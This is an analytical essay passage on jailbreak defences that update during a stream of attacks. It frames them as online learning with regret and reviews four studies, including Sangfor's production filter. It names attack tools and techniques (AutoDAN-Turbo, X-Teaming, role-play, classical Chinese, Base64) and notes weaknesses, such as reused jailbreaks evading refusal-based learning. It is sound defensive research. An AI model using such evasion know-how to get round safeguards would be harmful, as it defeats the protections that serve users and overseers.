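A developer can rerun a reported prompt to confirm that it jailbreaks the model, have people read the new training data, limit the influence of any one source, and test the new filter on harmless prompts before releasing it. Each of these steps takes time, and at Anthropic, evaluating a classifier already takes longer than training it.

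Adding the corruption term to the bound for late reports gives a rough idea of the trade-off:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\,T\ln N}{2}} + 2C$$

Suppose a developer has 1,000 filters and 10,000 rounds. It can respond to a report after 24 rounds, or after 99 if it checks the report first, and the checks catch nine out of ten false reports.

| False reports received | Bound without checks | Bound with checks |
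|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,129 | 1,878 |
| 500 | 1,929 | 1,958 |
| 1,000 | 2,929 | 2,058 |

Checking helps here only if more than about 5% of the reports are false. These are worst-case bounds, and they treat all reports alike. A developer would do better to focus its checks on reports that come from unknown people or would change the filter most. Anthropic's draft severity scale could help the developer decide which jailbreaks can wait. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

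Anthropic can also respond in two steps, with a crude restriction at once and a checked patch later. For the restriction, it can widen what it calls the safety margin, so that a request has to look more clearly harmless before the classifier lets it through. This doesn't require training on unchecked reports, and the company can reverse it. But on a service with a million harmless prompts a day, blocking an extra 2% of them for three days causes 60,000 false refusals. At c = 0.05, these add as much loss as 3,000 missed jailbreaks, so a restriction this broad makes sense only against a jailbreak that is very common or unusually dangerous.

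## How have defences that keep updating performed over a stream of attacks?

In four studies from 2025 and 2026, models let through far fewer jailbreaks with defences that updated themselves during a series of attacks than without them, and usually fewer than with fixed defences. None of the studies reports regret. Rough estimates from their data suggest that most losses occur before an update, a period that several of the tests leave out.

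*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) updates a small model that rewrites prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* update classifiers, and Le and colleagues update a library of written policies. The four systems also differ in what triggers an update and in how much the attacker learns.

| System | What changes | What triggers a change | What the attacker sees in the tests |
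|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and colleagues | A model that rewrites prompts | The protected model refuses a prompt | The model's replies and, for one attack, its gradients |
| *AdaptiveGuard* | A few parameters of a classifier | A prompt looks unfamiliar | Nothing, as the prompts are fixed |
| Le and colleagues | Written policies | A judge decides that an attack succeeded | The model's replies |
| *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* | A whole classifier | Staff confirm a new threat | Nothing, as the prompts are fixed |

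### Learning from refused prompts

Many attack programs send a long series of similar prompts and revise each one after a refusal. Kaneko and colleagues try to turn that series against the attacker. Their rewriter is a language model with at most 410 million parameters, and it rewords every prompt before the protected model sees it. Before the test, they train it to recover the plain harmful request from a jailbreak. They then reward it when harmful prompts draw refusals and harmless prompts draw good answers. Once attacks begin, it keeps learning:

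1. The protected model answers the rewritten prompt.
2. If the answer contains any of 208 stock refusal phrases, the system assumes that the prompt was harmful.
3. The system adjusts the rewriter so that such prompts draw a firmer refusal, and trains it again on a few old examples so that it doesn't forget them.

The system makes these adjustments once every five prompts. Because successive attack prompts are nearly alike, the adjustments would all push the rewriter in much the same direction and could fit it too closely to one attack. To prevent this, the system keeps a running average v of its past gradients (the directions in which it has changed the rewriter's parameters). It splits each new gradient g into a part that points along v and a part at right angles to it, and shrinks the first part:

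$$g' = \lambda\,g_{\parallel} + g_{\perp}, \qquad g_{\parallel} = \frac{g\cdot v}{|v|^2}\,v$$

With λ = 0.01, only 1% of the repeated part remains. If v points along the first axis, for example, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0.03, 4).

Kaneko and colleagues ran up to five attack programs from scratch against each version of the defence, so the attacks could adapt to it. They left the attack being tested out of the rewriter's initial training. The table gives the average success rate across the attacks, with Llama Guard judging the answers.

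| Protected model | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.8% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84.4% | 53.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.2% | 55.0% | 32.4% |

On Llama 3, the fixed rewriter lowers the attack success rate by 39 points, and the updates lower it by another 23. Removing the damping step raises the rate by about 11 points, so roughly half of the benefit of updating depends on that step.

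Updating only slightly worsened the models' answers to harmless questions, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when the output fits a reference answer better. Perplexity rose by 0.2 on each of the study's three models, to between 5.9 and 7.0, but was still lower than with no defence. However, perplexity doesn't directly count false refusals, which are the main risk of a system that keeps strengthening refusals.

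This system learns from refusals, which is unusual in online learning. It never learns from a successful jailbreak, because it cannot recognise one, whereas the halving algorithm can learn from its errors alone. The system needs no judge or reports and gets feedback immediately, but it depends on the attacker failing several times before he succeeds. If he copies a working jailbreak from a forum, his first attempt succeeds, the system learns nothing, and he can reuse the prompt.

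False refusals create the opposite problem. If the protected model refuses a harmless question, the system treats the question as an attack, which makes the same mistake more likely. Kaneko and colleagues limit this by penalising large departures from the rewriter's original parameters and by retraining on old examples.

### Learning from unfamiliar prompts

*AdaptiveGuard* updates when a prompt looks unlike its training data. Its filter, a version of the small 2019 language model GPT-2, labels prompts safe or unsafe. The filter represents each prompt as a list of numbers, and the system measures how far that list is from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one. If the smaller distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, the system trains the filter on the new prompt. This training adjusts only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, and takes 0.6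 seconds per prompt.

The system's filter was tested on ten jailbreak methods. For each method, it was updated after each of about 50 prompts and scored on how many of 50 other prompts of the same kind it blocked. It reached its best rate after a median of 2 updates, with a range of 2 to 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, took a median of 4. These low medians agree with RapidResponseBench, where a single example was enough to stop most prompts that used the same technique. Jailbreaks built from a fixed template were the easiest to learn, and requests in Base64 or Zulu were among the hardest.

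The researchers updated the filter only with jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, so the test leaves out the false alarms that a deployed version would face. On a set of 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. That works out to about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At those rates, a stream of 1,000 prompts with 20 jailbreaks would produce about 19 correct flags and 34 false alarms. If the system treated every flagged prompt as an attack, most of its updates would teach the filter to block harmless prompts.

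Some harmful requests also look familiar. When *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* retested the system on new kinds of misinformation written in plain language, the detector never fired, so the filter never adapted. On four other threats, the detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the training examples. The paper was promoting a rival system, but the weakness follows from the design, because a novelty detector that reacts to a prompt's form can easily miss a new subject in an ordinary form.

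### Learning from successful attacks

Le and colleagues update their defence only after an attack has succeeded. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the defence works through the instructions that the model receives:

1. When a request arrives, the system finds up to three stored policies that resemble it and adds them to the instructions, along with any broader policies that cover them.
2. After the exchange, a judge, which is a second call to the same model, decides whether the model did something harmful.
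3. If the answer is yes, the system stores the exchange and writes up to three policies from it. Each lists signs to look for and says how to respond.
4. The system merges a new policy with a similar old one, or groups related policies under a more general rule.

The library starts empty. The table gives the success rates of AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming within a fixed number of queries against a model with no defence, with the best of four fixed defences, and with the updating defence.

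| Model | Attack | No defence | Best fixed defence | Updating defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

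The updating defence beats the best fixed one by a very large margin on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and by a large margin for AutoDAN-Turbo on GLM-5.2. In the other three cases, the margin is between 1.6 and 3.4 points. Many of the published percentages are consistent with a test of 320 requests, and in a test that size chance alone could easily produce a gap of two or three points. The evidence that updating beats a good fixed defence is therefore strong for the most vulnerable model and weak for Kimi K3.

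The defence also helped when a malicious user gave orders directly to a DeepSeek agent with access to business or coding tools. It reduced the success rate of such attacks from 83–97%, depending on the type of work, to 22–31%.

Much of the protection comes from remembering attacks. Storing successful attacks and showing the model the relevant ones was enough to cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 42.3%. Writing policies from the attacks lowered it to 28.1%, and merging the policies into general rules lowered it to 17.8%. The 2026 multi-agent framework that starts with an empty memory of safety rules works in a similar way. These systems can respond to a single failure without retraining, and people can read or delete what they have learned. However, Le and colleagues concede that their defence may work less well on attacks very different from earlier ones.

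The effect on harmless work varies with the task. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, success on the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, stayed at 89.7%. On the harmless half of AgentHarm, whose tasks look more like misuse, the average score fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. On GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, scores on harmless business and coding tasks fell by at most about one point, and one score rose by nearly four points.

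Le and colleagues traced part of the AgentHarm loss to the updates themselves. A library that had learned only from attacks and then stayed fixed scored 64.7% on the harmless tasks, while one that kept learning during those tasks scored 63.1%. Some of the tasks involve steps that look criminal, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The defence's own judge falsely reported these as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate tasks.

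### Sangfor's production system

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a filter in commercial use at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the research as an intern there, so the results are partly a vendor's account of its own product.

Each round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that a new jailbreak technique or a new category of harmful content is getting past the filter. They write a description and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. The rest is automatic:

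1. Language models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts on the pattern of the examples, in roughly five hours.
2. The system checks the labels and keeps 50% to 70% of the prompts, with preference for those that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about. This takes about three hours.
3. It trains a new filter with 1.7 billion parameters, in about six hours.
4. If the new filter scores well enough on the new threat and hasn't become much worse on old ones, it goes into service. If not, the system gives it further training or generates new data.

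Four of the six rounds in the study took about 16 hours, and the other two took 24 because they needed further training. Sangfor's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that generate the examples were weak.

Three of the six threats in the study are jailbreak techniques: rewriting prompts in classical Chinese, framing them as role-play, and disguising them in mathematical symbols. The other three are subjects the filter hadn't covered. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks with the share of blocked prompts that are harmful.

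| Threat | Filter in service before the patch | After the patch | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Most of the test prompts came from Sangfor's own traffic, but the final filter also scored between 92 and 97 on prompts that the researchers generated with three published attacks. None of the filter's training data came from those attacks. All the test sets are fixed, so the scores don't measure how attackers responded to the patches.

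In the role-play round, patching Sangfor's filter helped mainly by reducing the number of harmless prompts it blocked. The share of harmless role-play prompts blocked fell from 66.9% to 1.7%, while the share of harmful ones blocked rose only from 97.4% to 97.7%. Counting only blocked jailbreaks would therefore make the patch look like a failure. In the repeated game, a patch like this can substantially reduce the defender's loss without stopping any more attacks.

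The 16 to 24 hours start when staff confirm a threat. They don't include the time before anyone notices the threat or the time needed to collect 30 examples, though some examples come from Sangfor's own testers and published research rather than successful attacks on customers. A new filter may also have to wait for a release review.

### Forgetting old attacks

An updating defence can lose protection it once had, so that old jailbreaks work again. The resulting losses add to regret, because regret compares the defence with a fixed filter, whose protection doesn't change.

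Sangfor avoids most forgetting by starting every round from the untrained base model and using all the data kept from earlier rounds, so the training set grows with every threat. The largest drop in the score on any threat, from its own patch to the end of the study, was 0.6 points, for role-play. On six public safety tests, the final filter scored at most 0.2 points lower than the original, and it scored higher on most of them.

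*AdaptiveGuard* also reports little forgetting, but its evidence is weaker. After the updates, the filter's F1 score on 640 harmful and 314 harmless prompts in ordinary wording was about 85%, and it varied by no more than 0.4 points during them. Yet a filter that blocked all 954 prompts would also do well, if F1 treats harmful prompts as the cases to find:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 640}{2 \times 640 + 314} \approx 80.3\%$$

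When the researchers retrained all of the filter's parameters instead of a few, it stopped every held-back jailbreak and its F1 score was 80.0%. A filter that refused everything would get nearly the same results, and this one may have learned to do so, since every update prompt was a jailbreak. The usual version does better, but if a filter blocked 85% of the harmful prompts, and 85% of the prompts it blocked were harmful, it would still refuse about 95 of the 314 harmless ones, or 30%.

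In another test, the researchers taught one filter all ten jailbreak methods in sequence. It blocked every held-back prompt of each method. When training on each method stopped once the filter blocked 95% of that method's test prompts, it blocked 98% on average. The researchers conclude that the filter remembers earlier attacks, but they seem to have tested each method only just after the filter learned it, so the filter could have forgotten the first method by the time it learned the tenth.

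A library of written policies is less prone to this problem, because adding a policy needn't change the others. But Le and colleagues select at most three policies directly for each request, so they may miss an old one that is still needed if the library is large.

### From success rates to regret

Calculating regret requires the defender's total loss over the stream and the total loss of the best fixed filter. These studies report only part of the defender's loss and hardly any of the best fixed filter's, but some of their comparisons can substitute for the latter.

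The test by Kaneko and colleagues comes close to measuring policy regret, because the rewriter without updates is a fixed filter facing attackers who respond to it from the start. If each harmful request counts as one round, the fixed rewriter on Llama 3 loses 55 rounds in 100 and the updating one loses about 32. Policy regret against that fixed rewriter is therefore about −23 per 100 requests. But the comparator class includes other fixed filters. The final version of the updating rewriter, used unchanged from the start, would be a harder standard and might have done better than either.

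Le and colleagues ran a similar comparison with X-Teaming on GLM-5.2. Over the whole stream, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with a library that stopped updating after 100 requests, and 9.4% with one that kept updating. If there were 320 requests, these rates correspond to 75, 43 and 30 successes, which would mean that continued updating prevented about 13 successes in the last 220 requests, or 6 per 100. Most of the reduction came from the updates in the first 100 requests, so later updates helped less.

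Regret can't exceed the defender's total loss, because losses can't be negative. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 with no defence and on 10 against the updating defence. If each request is a round, both ordinary regret and policy regret are at most 10, whatever filters the class contains. For comparison, Hedge's bound on ordinary regret for 1,000 filters and 100 rounds is 18.6.

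However, that run contained no harmless prompts, so a filter that refused everything would have had zero loss. If the class includes this filter, the regret is exactly 10, but the comparison is of little use for judging a practical defence. Suppose instead that the same 100 requests arrive among 4,900 harmless prompts, and that each false refusal adds 0.05 to the loss. Refusing everything then loses 245, and a better standard is the final library, used from the start. Most of the early requests succeeded while the library was still empty, and a few isolated successes came later. If the final library would have stopped seven of the ten successful requests and refused the same harmless prompts as the evolving one, the regret against it would be 7.

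That estimate comes from a single run. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 17.8% of the time against the same model on the full set of requests, compared with 10% on the 100 requests. One would expect a lower rate on the full set, since a longer stream gives the library more to learn from. The 100 requests may have been easier to defend against than the rest, or results may vary widely between runs.

The attack program also stops working on a request once it succeeds, so the test counts each jailbreak once. A real attacker would keep using a prompt that works. This reuse makes little difference if the defence updates right after the exchange, as the one by Le and colleagues does, but it can account for most successful attacks if an update takes a day.

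Sangfor's gambling round can illustrate the size of that effect. The original filter blocked 42.6% of harmful gambling requests and 17.8% of harmless prompts on the subject. After the patch, the figures were 98.9% and 1.5%. Suppose that 100 prompts of each kind arrive every day. The daily losses are then:

| Filter | Harmful requests answered | False refusals | Loss per day at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
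| Original | 57.4 | 17.8 | 58.3 |
| Patched | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Each day of delay adds about 57 to regret, compared with using the patched filter from the start. If Sangfor's staff notice the threat at once and the patch takes a day, regret is about 57. If they notice it after 30 days, regret is about 1,770, and shortening the automatic part of the process from three days to one would lower the total by only about 6%. The example slightly overstates the loss, because the filter in service when the gambling threat arose was better than the original. It also assumes that attackers would have sent the same prompts to either filter, and compares Sangfor's filter with one the company hadn't yet built.

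### How a test could measure regret

A direct measurement would need a dated stream of harmful and harmless prompts in realistic proportions, with new techniques appearing over time and old ones returning. *JailbreaksOverTime* already simulates part of this, day by day for 2023, although its attackers don't respond to the filter. The experimenter would then proceed as follows:

1. Before the test, fix the cost of a false refusal and the rule for deciding which filters belong to the comparator class.
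2. For every prompt, record the decision of the filter in place before any update, and obtain the correct label from someone other than the defence's own judge.
3. Save a copy of the filter after each update.
4. At the end, run every saved copy and every other filter in the class on the whole stream, and subtract the lowest total loss from the defender's.

*AdaptiveGuard* comes close to the second step, since it logs the filter's prediction on each prompt before training on that prompt. But it reports how many held-out prompts the filter blocked rather than the filter's running total of errors.

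Sangfor could carry out the fourth step with the seven versions of its filter, from the original to the sixth update, if it kept the traffic and had reliable labels for it. If all seven had been available from the start, Hedge would have guaranteed at most about 99 more losses than the best single version over 10,000 prompts. Comparing the company's actual regret with that figure would give a rough idea of whether it was large.

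This procedure measures only ordinary regret. To estimate policy regret, the experimenter would have to freeze each saved copy of the filter and run the attack programs against it from the beginning, with the same number of queries. The programs would also have to remember what they learned from one request to the next and reuse any jailbreak that still works. Since results vary, each copy would need several runs. Seven copies, 320 requests and five runs would require 11,200 attacks, which is expensive but feasible with automated programs. Testing with human attackers would be more realistic, but few people could repeat the work on all seven copies without using what they had learned from earlier ones.
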